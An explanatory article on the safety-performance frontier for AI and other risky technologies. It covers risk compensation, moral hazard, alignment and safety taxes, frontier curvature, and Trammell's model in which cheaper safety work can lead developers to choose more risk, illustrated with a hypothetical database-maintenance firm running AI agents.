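# The safety-performance frontier, and how technical progress changes the safety that developers choose

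## Safety, performance and the frontier between them

The safety-performance frontier is the set of best combinations of safety and performance that a developer of a risky technology can reach with present knowledge. A developer on the frontier can gain safety only by giving up performance, such as speed or output, and vice versa. Research can move the frontier outward, letting a developer have more of one without less of the other. The developer still decides where on the new frontier to operate, so an advance in safety research may not make the technology as much safer in use as it could, or safer at all.

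In August 2022 Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds interactive models of AI competition, asked why a discovery about AI safety might not make deployed systems any safer. In its hypothetical example, researchers discover how to align many AI systems, so that they act according to human values, with a fairly small loss of performance. The researchers tell every relevant company and government, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

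The group posed the puzzle to introduce its SPT Model, a web app named after the safety-performance tradeoff and based on a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. The group's answer is that companies may use the breakthrough to build more capable systems, particularly when they face competitors. How often developers would do this is a hard question, and it is easily confused because "this method makes AI safer" sounds like the same claim as "AI has become safer".

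### A firm that runs AI agents

A hypothetical firm uses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to maintain other companies' databases. The firm fears a disaster in which an agent permanently erases a customer's records. It can run its agents slowly, with tests before each change, or quickly, with hardly any tests.

*Safety* is the probability that the firm gets through a year without the disaster. *Performance* is what the firm gains if the disaster does not happen, and the number of tasks it finishes per day can serve as a proxy. Because performance assumes no disaster, a firm that finishes 2,000 tasks a day at 92% safety has a performance of 2,000, with no reduction for the 8% chance of losing everything.

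Speed is one kind of performance. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use "performance" to mean whatever makes a developer competitive against its peers. They distinguish performance gained through investment from performance gained through how a developer uses the system it has. A carmaker that lets its self-driving mode operate on city streets as well as highways gets more performance out of the same car. The firm that runs its agents faster does something similar.

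Survival probabilities multiply over months or machines, so it is easier to measure the risk of disaster as a *hazard*, which adds. A cumulative hazard of H leaves a survival probability of e^(−H). For example, two half-years with a hazard of 0.04 each make a year with a hazard of 0.08. The probability of surviving the year is e^(−0.08), or 92.3%, which matches multiplying the 96.1% probability of surviving each half-year. A small hazard nearly equals the probability of disaster, which is 7.7% in this example. Economists who model AI races also use the word "hazard", often for a risk that all the rivals share, as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

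Suppose the firm's yearly hazard is 0.02 times the square of its speed, with speed in thousands of tasks a day. The last two columns of the table show what happens if a new monitoring method halves the hazard at every speed. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

| Tasks per day | Hazard before | Safety before | Hazard after | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 98.0% | 0.01 | 99.0% |
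| 2,000 | 0.08 | 92.3% | 0.04 | 96.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.18 | 83.5% | 0.09 | 91.4% |
| 4,000 | 0.32 | 72.6% | 0.16 | 85.2% |

If nobody knows a better way to run the agents, the "before" columns show the firm's frontier. Modeling Cooperation compare such a curve to the trade-off between risk and return in stock-market investing. A firm can also do worse than its frontier. For example, it might run at 2,000 tasks a day with a hazard of 0.12, which gives only 88.7% safety, because someone set the agents' access permissions carelessly. Fixing the permissions would improve safety without slowing the work, so the firm does not yet face a trade-off.

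The firm's *chosen safety* is the safety level at the point it picks on the frontier. If it settles on 2,000 tasks a day, its chosen safety is 92.3%, even though 98% is also on the frontier. The *performance boundary* is the level beyond which more performance is unattainable or not worth its cost, whatever risk the firm would accept. For example, if customers have only 4,000 tasks a day to hand out, a firm with no fear of disaster would run at that boundary.

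### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

When the firm slows from 3,000 tasks a day to 2,000 with its old methods, it moves along its frontier, trading output for safety. The new monitoring method shifts the frontier itself, so a firm that stays at 2,000 tasks a day goes from 92.3% to 96.1% safety.

The firm may not stay there, since higher speeds now carry less risk than they used to. At 2,400 tasks a day, the new hazard is about 0.058 and safety is 94.4%, so the increase in speed has undone 44% of the fall in hazard. At about 2,830 tasks, safety is back to 92.3%. At 3,000, it is 91.4%, lower than at the start, although the new frontier is safer than the old one at every speed. These are cases of partial, full and more than full *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Predicting which will occur requires a theory of what the firm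 wants and what its rivals do, because the arithmetic alone gives no reason to expect any one of them.

The monitoring method worked, but the firm that moved to 2,830 tasks used the whole gain to increase output, so its accident records show no improvement. Someone who had only those records might well conclude that the method was useless. They would also need a record of the firm's speed to distinguish a failed safety method from a successful one whose benefit went to output.

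Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes the same distinction from the point of view of someone who wants AI developers to be safer. That person can work on "safety tech", which pushes the frontier out, or on the "safety budget", which is how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety. A larger budget might mean adding safeguards or, at the extreme, declining to train or deploy a model. The essay also suggests a different measure of performance, the developer's rate of progress compared with the rate it would achieve if it ignored the risk of its own AI causing harm. By this measure, a safeguard might reduce performance as much as slowing the whole company by 20% would.

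According to the essay, this picture can fail when a developer is under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff. The developer may adopt whatever measures satisfy them, and these need not be the measures that remove the most risk for the least cost. It is then inside its frontier. A better safety technique may go unused, and a bigger "budget" may go to something that only looks safe. The frontier still describes what such a developer could achieve, but not how it chooses.

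Research can lower the firm's risk at a given performance, as the monitoring method did, and this is *safety progress*. It can also raise the performance available at a given risk, for example with a model that finishes 2,500 tasks a day at the hazard that 2,000 used to carry. When the whole curve shifts, both describe the same change, but they differ when a method makes only slow operation safer.

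Research can also lower the cost of *human oversight*, the work of people who check, approve or correct what the agents do. Suppose staff review 200 of the 2,000 daily tasks at six minutes each, which takes 20 hours. With a tool that halves the time per review, the firm can improve safety by checking 400 tasks for the same wages, or it can check the same 200 and save ten hours of work a day without any gain in safety.

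### Risk compensation, moral hazard and crowding out

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, defines risk compensation as a behaviour that makes an unwanted event less likely inducing another that makes it more likely. The study separates this from risk homeostasis, the hypothesis that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and act to restore it. To compensate, the database firm only has to notice that speed has become less dangerous. It doesn't need a preferred level of risk. The best-known claims of risk compensation concern driving, where the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that motorists largely offset the gains from safer cars.

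*Moral hazard* arises when someone else bears the harm from a person's decisions. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* gives the examples of people with flood insurance, who have less to lose by buying a house on a flood plain, and someone who locks a friend's door less carefully than their own. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, prefer the term "risk compensation" when the same person adopts the safeguard and takes the risk.

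Risk compensation is different from moral hazard. A mountaineer who buys a better rope and then tries a harder route is compensating for risk, but bears the consequences alone. A firm has a moral hazard problem if its customers would bear the whole loss from a wiped database, even if safety methods never improve. AI developers can easily have both problems. Much of the damage from a serious AI disaster would fall on outsiders, which reduces developers' incentive to choose safety from the start, and a later safety advance may then tempt them to go faster still. Modeling Cooperation lists harm to outsiders and the absence of regulation among the factors that make emerging technologies especially prone to risk compensation.

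In safety research, *crowding out* happens when outside safety work replaces the developer's own. Suppose the firm's original hazard of 0.08 already included the effect of an in-house monitoring team. A university publishes a free method that does the same job, and the firm dissolves the team. Speed stays at 2,000 tasks a day, hazard stays at 0.08, and the firm saves some salaries. The accident record is the same as it would be under full risk compensation, but the firm has taken the gain as lower spending on safety rather than extra speed.

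Writers do not use these terms consistently. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* treats moral hazard as another name for risk compensation. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* calls "moral hazard" a misnomer for the worry that talk of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and classes the worry as crowding out. The labels matter because the remedies differ. Making a firm pay for its customers' losses addresses moral hazard, but it would not stop the firm from speeding up after a safety advance. If the firm bore all the losses it caused, it is not obvious that anyone should stop it from speeding up.

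### Risk per use and total harm

Instead of changing how fast its agents work, the firm could run more of them. Suppose one fleet handles 2,000 tasks a day, and the monitoring method halves the fleet's yearly hazard from 0.08 to 0.04, which also halves the risk per task. Encouraged by this, the firm wins new customers and runs three such fleets, whose disasters are independent of one another. The total hazard is then 0.12, and the chance of at least one disaster in the year rises from the original 7.7% to 11.3%.

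The agents are then twice as safe per task, but disasters are more likely overall. A customer deciding whether to hand over one database cares about the risk per task, while a regulator who has to deal with every wiped database cares about the total. Harm also depends on the severity of each disaster, and agents with access to more important records can do more damage each time. Growth in use also brings benefits, so a rise in total harm does not by itself show that the expansion was a mistake. But a falling accident rate per task is weak evidence of falling harm unless someone also reports the number of tasks.

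### The "safety tax"

AI researchers often describe what developers give up for safety as a tax. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave at the EA Global conference in San Francisco in August 2019 and linked that October in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) had argued that an aligned system takes longer to build because developers must write extra code, do more testing and avoid some of the fastest methods.

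Jensen and colleagues credit Christiano with the term "safety tax", which the EA Forum entry *Alignment tax* treats as a synonym for "alignment tax". The entry also says that Christiano divides the work into paying the tax and reducing it. Paying it means moving along the frontier towards safety, and reducing it means shifting the frontier.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the AI researcher Jan Leike, divides the burden of aligning a model into lost performance, development resources such as researchers' time, and delay before deployment. Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing power an aligned model needs, when it is used, to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that human raters preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model trained to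 follow instructions, to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

Jensen and colleagues express this range of cases with the equation s = A·X^α·p^(−θ), where s is a developer's odds of avoiding disaster, X is the computing power it spends on safety, p is performance, and A, α and θ are constants. A high θ means a heavy safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds, so a developer at 12 to 1 (92.3% safety) falls to 6 to 1 (85.7%). If α is 0.5, the developer must then quadruple its safety computing to return to 12 to 1. If θ is zero or below, raising performance does not reduce safety, which the paper suggests may happen where customers will not buy an unsafe product, as with self-driving cars.

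A single θ is a simplification. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* lets the tax vary with a technology's capability. Some problems have solutions that developers find once and then apply cheaply, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals, while others, such as computer security, require new spending as the technology advances. Because safety is a matter of degree, he draws a separate curve for each level of risk people might tolerate.

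The tax can also vary between tasks. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) proposes reserving expensive, very safe agents for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which are fewer than 1% of all tasks. If these agents cost ten times as much as ordinary ones and handled exactly 1% of equally sized tasks, the total bill would rise by 9%. The saving depends on identifying the dangerous tasks in advance.

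## How the curvature of the frontier affects chosen safety

When customers or rivals push a developer to perform better, the amount of safety it gives up depends partly on the shape of its frontier. On a graph of the database firm's options, with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, the frontier slopes downward. Where the slope is steeper, the firm has to give up fewer daily tasks for one more percentage point of safety.

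As the firm gets safer, it has to give up more tasks for each extra point of safety. With the original methods, slowing from 4,000 tasks a day to 3,000 adds 10.9 points of safety, so the firm gives up about 92 daily tasks per point. Slowing to 2,000 adds another 8.8 points, at about 114 tasks per point, and slowing to 1,000 adds 5.7 more, at about 175 tasks per point. *Curvature* is how quickly the number of tasks given up per point changes along the frontier.

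Economists draw the same kind of graph for a country that can make two goods. In *Resources and Trade*, a chapter of an international economics textbook, the goods are cloth and food. The country produces at the point where the food it gives up for another unit of cloth equals the price of cloth relative to food. Safety has no such market price, so the developer's choice depends instead on how much performance it is willing to give up for more safety. If the database firm would give up at most 135 tasks a day for another point of safety, it slows to 2,000 tasks a day, where gaining another point means losing 135 tasks.

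### Shapes a frontier can take

On a straight frontier, the firm gives up the same amount of performance for each added unit of safety, wherever it starts. The firm's frontier would be nearly straight if all its tasks were alike and it could do each one only in a slow, safe way or a fast, risky way. Switching any task to the slow method would then add the same amount of time and remove the same amount of risk.

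A frontier that bows outward is probably more common, because a sensible firm starts with the precautions that sacrifice the least performance for the safety they add. The same precaution also adds more safety on some tasks than on others. For example, slowing down adds much more safety for the most dangerous changes to a database than for routine ones.

The frontier has a kink wherever the number of tasks a firm must give up for another point of safety jumps. Suppose that customers' systems can back up every change as long as the agents do no more than 2,000 tasks a day. Above that speed, a firm must give up 50 tasks a day to gain a point of safety, but below it the firm must give up 500, because only minor risks remain. Any firm willing to give up between 50 and 500 tasks for a point will run at exactly 2,000. Two firms with very different levels of concern about disaster could therefore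 choose the same speed, so an observer could learn little about their values from it.

The frontier also has a vertical stretch at the performance boundary, which for the database firm is 4,000 tasks a day. Modeling Cooperation suggests that AI companies might operate there if they were not safety-conscious. Along this stretch, a firm can become safer without losing any tasks, for example by correcting careless access permissions, until it reaches 72.6% safety. Gaining the next percentage point means giving up about 86 tasks a day. This creates another kink, so a firm willing to give up 80 tasks a day for a point runs at the same speed as one willing to give up none. Modeling Cooperation's model holds the boundary fixed, though the group notes that safety improvements might lead researchers to push it outward.

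Finally, safety and performance can rise together along the first part of a frontier, so developers there face no trade-off between them.

### How pressure for performance moves the choice

A simple equation can produce frontiers with different amounts of curvature:

s^a + p^a = 1

Here s is safety and p is performance, each scaled so that its maximum is 1. The frontier is a straight line if a is 1 and a quarter circle if a is 2. As a increases, the frontier approaches a right-angled corner, where the developer can have close to the maximum of both.

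Suppose the developer maximises a payoff of s·p^w, where w is the weight it puts on performance. If w is 1 and a disaster would leave the developer with nothing, the payoff is its expected performance. A higher w might describe a market where a small lead wins most of the customers. Doubling performance at a given level of safety doubles the payoff if w is 1, but multiplies it by eight if w is 3.

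To find the best choice, substitute p = (1 − s^a)^(1/a) into the payoff and set the derivative with respect to s to zero. This gives 1 − s^a = w·s^a, so chosen safety is

s = (1/(1+w))^(1/a).

The table shows what happens when w rises from 1 to 3.

| a | Safety, w = 1 | Safety, w = 3 | Performance, w = 1 | Performance, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
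| 4 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The developer on the straight frontier loses half its safety, while the one with a = 4 loses about a sixth. At the original choice, where s and p are equal, the rise in w means that each developer would give up only a third as much performance as before for a little more safety. This is less than the frontier requires, so each developer moves toward performance. On the frontier with a = 4, the performance gained per unit of safety given up falls quickly, from 1 to 0.44, and the developer soon stops. On the straight frontier it stays at 1, so the developer continues until safety is so scarce that one more unit is again worth a unit of performance.

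The comparison slightly favors the curved frontier, because a higher a also gives the developer more options. The frontier with a = 4 lies outside the straight one everywhere except at the ends, so its developer starts out safer. The chosen hazard is ln(1+w)/a, so raising w from 1 to 3 doubles the hazard whatever the curvature, from 0.69 to 1.39 if a is 1 and from 0.17 to 0.35 if a is 4.

To isolate the effect of curvature, we can shrink the a = 4 frontier until the developer with w = 1 starts at 0.50 safety and 0.50 performance, as on the straight frontier. When w rises to 3, safety falls to 0.42 on the curved frontier, which raises the hazard by 25%, and to 0.25 on the straight one, which doubles it. So curvature reduces the loss of safety from pressure for performance, even when the starting safety is the same.

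### Corner choices

The developer on the straight frontier still chose a mix of safety and performance, which economists call an *interior* choice, because its payoff multiplies the two and would be zero if either were zero. If the payoff adds them instead, a straight frontier leads to a *corner* choice, with as much as possible of one and as little as possible of the other.

An additive payoff is plausible. One of the definitions that Redwood Research offers for its trade-off model measures safety as the probability that a developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness as the probability that no one else causes one. A developer that wants to minimise the total chance of catastrophe can add the two risks, as long as both are small.

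Such a developer might, for example, be deciding whether to delay a system by up to twelve months. Each month of delay removes 1 percentage point of risk from its own system and adds 0.9 points of risk from less careful rivals. Total risk falls by 0.1 points a month, so the developer waits the full twelve months. If the rivals added 1.1 points a month, it would not wait at all. A delay in between is not the best choice in either case, because each month changes total risk by the same amount.

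The developer has little at stake in this decision, because picking the wrong end raises total risk by only 1.2 points. But the choice changes the risk from the developer's own system by 12 points. A modest revision to an estimate about rivals could therefore make a very cautious developer look reckless, even if its values stayed the same.

A frontier that bows outward prevents this kind of jump from full safety to none. Suppose the developer maximises s + p and the highest attainable performance rises from 0.99 to 1.01. On a straight frontier, chosen safety drops from 1 to 0. On the frontier with a = 4, which bows outward, it drops from 0.842 to 0.840. If the frontier bows inward, each further point of safety reduces performance by less than the last, and a developer with an additive payoff chooses either maximum safety or maximum performance, as on a straight frontier.

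### When safety and performance rise together

An unreliable product may be both unsafe and unsellable. Suppose that without any tests the firm's agents attempt 4,500 tasks a day, but customers send back a third of the work, leaving 3,000 finished tasks. Adding a quick automatic test slows the agents to 4,000 attempts, but customers send back only 5%, leaving 3,800 finished tasks, 800 more than before. The test also makes the product safer, because it catches some of the commands that would have erased a customer's records.

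On the graph, the curve runs up and to the right until performance peaks, then bends back to the left as further testing starts to reduce the number of tasks completed. A firm that cares only about performance will choose the peak even without a regulator, so it is important how safe the peak is.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes in a footnote that safety is an aspect of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent, but it uses "performance" for narrower qualities that trade off against safety, such as cost, speed or reasoning ability. The rising stretch of the frontier, where safety and performance increase together, corresponds to a negative safety tax in the equation from Jensen and colleagues.

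Li (2015) gives another reason why more output and less harm might go together. In Li's model of an economy, inputs such as labour generate by-products that impair production, and the damage can be so severe that using all the inputs becomes inefficient. The database firm would have this problem if it ran so many agents that they kept overwriting one another's changes. Switching some of them off would then increase both output and safety.

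A rising stretch can also come from the way a language model works. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, pictures a model's internal state as a point in a space with many dimensions. Moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and moving it in another makes it more capable. Alignment training can move it by at most a distance B. If the angle between the two directions is α, the largest safety gain ΔS that is available with a capability change of ΔC is

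ΔS = ΔC·cos α + sin α·√(B² − ΔC²).

At 90 degrees, the part of this curve where neither quantity falls is a quarter circle, the a = 2 case above, and a developer that cares only about capability gains no safety. At 60 degrees, the same developer also gains half of B in safety, and one that cares only about safety gains half of B in capability. Safety and capability trade off only on the part of the curve between those two choices. At 120 degrees, pursuing capability alone reduces safety by half of B.

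At an angle of zero, the equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, although Young calls this a trade-off. The harshest trade-off is at 180 degrees. Young's proposed "tax rate", the square of cos α, also doesn't distinguish between helping safety and harming it, since it is 25% at both 60 and 120 degrees. Safety in this model is a distance inside the network, which would still have to be related to the probability of a disaster.

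Commercial pressure can make a product reliable enough to sell and still leave most of the risk of catastrophe in place, because customers punish failures that they notice and that happen to them. They will notice if a firm botches a third of its tasks. But a disaster with a yearly hazard of 0.08, which a firm suffers about once in twelve years, hardly affects sales until it happens, and harm to outsiders may never affect them. Products on the market will also tend to come from firms that have already made the changes on the rising stretch, where safety raises performance, so most of the safety improvements they still lack would reduce performance.

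### Estimating the curve from a few points

One objection to this analysis is that researchers never observe a whole frontier. They try a handful of methods and settings, then draw a line through the best results.

*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) compared two ways of training a Qwen language model to put less value on power: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The paper plotted six saved versions of the model from each training run, comparing progress toward the goal with side effects on the model's values as a whole. The best versions from each method formed separate frontiers in different regions of the graph, so someone who tried only one method could mistake its limits for those of the technology.

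*Selective Generalization* trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to give misaligned answers to medical questions while trying to keep it aligned on other subjects. Mixing in about 300 examples of good behaviour did not improve the model's general alignment until the researchers gave those examples extra weight, and then it learned the medical task less well. They found a consistent frontier between learning the medical task and staying aligned elsewhere. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 100, with 80 as the cut-off for an aligned answer. A different cut-off could stretch one part of the frontier more than another, so its apparent curvature depends partly on the scoring.

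A developer can often choose sensibly without seeing the whole curve, because it only has to know whether the next bit of safety is worth the performance it would give up. Predicting the effect of a large move is harder. If the database firm had tried only 3,000 and 2,000 tasks a day, it would know that each percentage point of safety gained between them took an average of 114 tasks a day. If it assumed the frontier was a straight line, it would expect to reach 98% safety by giving up another 650 tasks a day, but it would actually have to give up 1,000.

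The method of measurement can also make a frontier look straighter than it is. One way to balance safety and capability is to average a model's weights from before and after alignment training. In Young's geometry, this traces a straight line inside the curved frontier. When the safety and capability directions are at 90 degrees, the halfway point on the line gives gains of 0.5B in both, while the frontier allows 0.71B in both. An analyst who mistook the line for the frontier would overestimate how far safety falls under pressure.

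Young's curve is reliable only near the starting model, because the safety and capability directions may rotate when training changes the model a lot. Using the curve also requires measuring the angle between these directions, which may change as models grow. Young expects some of the overlap between safety and capability to shrink in larger models, where unrelated features no longer have to share space. Other overlap would remain because the tasks require it. For example, persuasive writing and manipulation both depend on modelling what a reader believes. Young proposes distinguishing the two kinds of overlap by measuring how much added safety reduces each capability in models of different sizes.

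Safety is usually harder to measure than performance, because disasters are rare. A firm with 92.3% yearly safety has a 45% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, compared with 82% for a firm with 98% yearly safety. Ten years without a disaster are therefore only weak evidence that a firm is the safer kind, and AI developers replace their systems in much less than ten years.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends measuring the trade-off in conditions as close as possible to real deployment. It gives the example of comparing, on realistic tasks, AI designs that reason in a form people can read with designs that don't. Such a test could show which design to use, but estimating the frontier's curvature would take at least one more design between them, and all three would have to be on the frontier. If the middle one were badly tuned, the frontier would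 look straighter than it is, or even bowed inward.

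## How a single developer responds when safety becomes cheaper

A developer with no rivals may still respond to a safety advance by taking more risk. Trammell (2024) studies this possibility with a small model in *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Under assumptions that look fairly ordinary, research that makes a technology safer at every level of use leads the developer to choose a higher probability of disaster. Trammell doesn't think this is the usual outcome, and most of the argument is about which assumptions produce it.

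### The model

People outside the company do an amount S of safety work. The developer sees this work and then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. The system either causes a catastrophe at once or proves safe. The probability of survival is

P = e^(−C/S).

The hazard is therefore C/S. Doubling capability doubles it, and doubling safety work halves it.

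The developer's payoff is zero if the catastrophe happens and C + k if it doesn't. The constant k is the value the developer places on life without the technology, relative to the disaster. If k is positive, the developer would rather have no advanced AI than suffer the catastrophe. If the disaster is bankruptcy, k could be the value of the company's other business, which would also be lost.

The developer maximises its expected payoff, e^(−C/S)·(C + k). Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives C + k = S, so

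C = S − k,

or C = 0 if S is less than k. Chosen safety is then e^(−(1 − k/S)) whenever S is at least k.

| Safety work S | Capability, k = 1 | Survival, k = 1 | Survival, k = 0 | Survival, k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

When k is 1, safety work lowers the chance of survival. At S = 1 the technology is so dangerous that the developer doesn't build it, and survival is certain. At S = 2 the developer builds a system with a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. At S = 10 it builds a system with a capability of 9, and the chance falls to 41%. If it had kept the capability at 1, the chance would have risen to 90%.

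The developer is choosing rationally. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 at S = 2 to 4.07 at S = 10, and anyone with the same k who shared equally in the benefits would agree with its choices, but someone who values life without the technology more highly would not. For an outsider with a k of 5, the expected payoff falls from 5 to 3.6 when S rises from 1 to 2, because the developer starts using a technology that the outsider would not use until S passed 5.

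If k is zero, the developer considers life without the technology as bad as the disaster. It therefore sets C equal to S, so the probability of survival is 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past technological disasters, claims that operators can use safety technology "to equalize their risk tolerance". That matches the k = 0 case, which is only one case of this model.

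A negative k means that going without the technology is worse than the disaster. A patient who would rather die in surgery than live with an untreated illness has a negative k. A developer with a negative k takes very large risks when safety is poor, but safety work does raise its chance of avoiding disaster, from 0.14 at S = 1 to 0.33 at S = 10. Trammell considers a positive k more typical for AI, which seems right for most people, though perhaps not for everyone who wants to build it.

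### Why the chosen hazard equals an elasticity

The payoff C + k is less restrictive than it looks, because Trammell defines a unit of capability as whatever adds one unit to the developer's payoff. Any payoff that keeps growing can be written this way. But as a commenter on the post pointed out, C then isn't a test score or an amount of computing power, so it is hard to have intuitions about how quickly survival should fall as C rises.

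It is easier to keep C in ordinary units and let the payoff on survival be any function U(C). The developer maximises the logarithm of its expected payoff, ln U(C) − C/S. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by C gives

C/S = C·U′(C)/U(C).

The left side is the chosen hazard, and the right side is the *elasticity* of the payoff with respect to capability, roughly the percentage by which the payoff grows when capability grows by 1%. Safety work changes the chosen hazard only by changing C. Cheaper safety therefore raises survival only if the elasticity falls as capability grows.

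If the payoff is C + k, where C is capability and k is a constant, the elasticity is C/(C + k). When k and capability are both 1, half the payoff comes from the technology, so 1% more capability adds 0.5% to the payoff and the chosen hazard is 0.5. At a capability of 9, the technology supplies 90% of the payoff and the hazard is 0.9. The developer becomes less careful because the part of its payoff that doesn't depend on capability is a shrinking share of the total. With other payoffs, the elasticity falls as capability grows, for example when extra capability soon stops being useful. A developer with such a payoff would take some of the gain as safety.

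The database firm's hazard rises with the square of its speed, so each 1% of extra speed adds about 2% to the hazard, and the firm chooses a hazard equal to half the elasticity. Suppose an erased database would also destroy other business that the firm values as much as 10,500 daily tasks. Its best speed is then 2,000 tasks a day, where the elasticity is 2,000/12,500, or 0.16, and the hazard is 0.08. After the monitoring method halves the hazard at every speed, the best speed rises to about 3,560 tasks a day, where the elasticity is 0.253 and the hazard is 0.127. Safety falls from 92.3% to 88.1%. This is more than full risk compensation, even though the firm has no competitors and understands its risks perfectly.

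The result doesn't depend on the hazard being proportional to C. The commenter who questioned the units of capability also thought there should be some useful AI that poses no risk of catastrophe, which e^(−C/S) rules out. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still perfectly safe. Risk might also rise slowly at first, as it does if survival is 1 − C²/S. With k = 0, the developer then sets C to the square root of S/3. Survival is two thirds for every S, which is a different level from before, but the developer still compensates fully for increases in S.

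Trammell goes too far, though, in claiming that all the results also hold when survival is S/(C + S). The expected payoff is then S(C + k)/(C + S), which keeps rising with C whenever S is greater than k. The developer would then want unlimited capability, and survival would fall towards zero instead of settling at 0.37. The results therefore depend heavily on how steeply risk rises at high capability, which nobody knows for advanced AI.

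### Carrots and potatoes

Trammell explains the model by comparing the developer to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If a government pays for better carrot farming to get people to eat more carrots, carrots become cheaper. The shopper will probably not buy fewer carrots, but she might buy either more or fewer potatoes.

If she only wants calories, the two vegetables are *substitutes*, and she replaces potatoes with the cheaper carrots. If she likes a stew with a certain ratio of carrots to potatoes, they are *complements*, and she spends some of what she saves on extra potatoes. In an intermediate case, her satisfaction is the number of carrots multiplied by the number of potatoes. She then spends the same share of her budget on each vegetable whatever the prices are, so when carrots get cheaper she buys as many potatoes as before.

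Capability corresponds to carrots and the probability of survival to potatoes. Doubling S allows twice the capability at the same survival probability, so the developer gives up half as much survival for each unit of capability. Safety work therefore corresponds to carrot-farming technology, despite its name. A funder who pays for safety work reduces how much survival the developer must give up for capability, but whether the developer also chooses a higher survival probability depends on its preferences.

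When k is zero, the developer's expected payoff is P·C, the in-between case, and survival doesn't change. When k is positive, the expected payoff is P·C + k·P. The extra term rewards survival even without any capability, so the developer can do well with high survival and little capability. This makes the two closer substitutes, so as capability gets cheaper, the developer gives up some survival for more of it.

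Safety work backfires for the developer that cares more about what it could lose, but that developer is still safer than the k = 0 developer at every level of S in the table. It started out extremely cautious because the technology was a bad deal, so it had a lot of caution to give up when the deal improved.

Trammell argues that safety work reduces the survival probability a developer gives up for each extra unit of capability, rather than increasing it. Survival is already certain when capability is zero, so research can only improve it at higher levels of capability. Raising S from 2 to 4 adds nothing to the probability of survival at C = 0, but adds 17 percentage points at C = 1 and 25 at C = 3. The argument holds only on average over a range that starts at zero, and the gain falls to 8 points by C = 10. Research could also target a narrower range of capability.

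### A ceiling on the payoff

So far, the model puts no limit on how much the developer can gain from more capability. In practice, more capable systems cost more, and customers have a limited amount of work for them. Trammell therefore sets a maximum on C, and this maximum serves as the performance boundary.

Suppose k is 1 and C can't exceed 3. The cap has no effect up to S = 4, and survival falls from 1 to 0.47. Beyond that, the developer would like more capability but can't get it, so further safety work makes the same system safer. Survival rises to 0.61 at S = 6 and 0.74 at S = 10, where it would be 0.41 without the cap. A graph of survival against safety work is therefore U-shaped. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) had earlier discussed risk compensation in AI under the name "the dangerous valley problem".

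If a developer starts at S = 2, survival falls below its initial 0.61 and doesn't recover until safety work has tripled. If it starts at S = 1, survival never fully recovers, because the developer wasn't using the technology and so faced no risk. Funding a modest amount of safety research could therefore make things worse, even if funding much more would make them better.

The database firm's safety also falls and then rises as methods improve, because the firm can't run faster than 4,000 tasks a day. Its safety is lowest, at 87.1%, when a new method is just good enough to make that speed the firm's best choice. A method that cut the hazard at each speed to a quarter of its original value would return safety to its original 92.3%, with the firm running twice as fast as before. Cutting the hazard to an eighth would raise safety to 96.1%.

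Trammell finds the sudden change at the cap implausible, since an airline would presumably respond at least slightly to safer planes, however safe they already were. In his explanation, real payoffs flatten out as they approach their maximum, so the last bit of payoff takes a huge increase in capability, as engineers would normally measure it, and a large increase in risk. A developer therefore always stops a little short of the maximum. A safety advance always moves the developer a little closer to it, so compensation weakens near the cap but doesn't disappear.

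In the model, risk compensation is therefore more than full when two conditions hold. The developer must prefer life without the technology to the disaster, and concern about safety must be keeping its performance far below the level it would otherwise choose. Trammell suspects that the second condition fails more often, and he expects risk compensation to be only partial in most cases.

### Aircraft and heroin

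Aircraft are Trammell's example of a technology that has crossed the valley. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than today. Early safety improvements led to more crashes by making it worthwhile to fly. Later ones greatly reduced the probability of a crash per flight, because there was little left to gain from recklessness. Trammell suggests that flying recklessly would get passengers a slightly cheaper ticket and save them the few minutes spent on the safety video.

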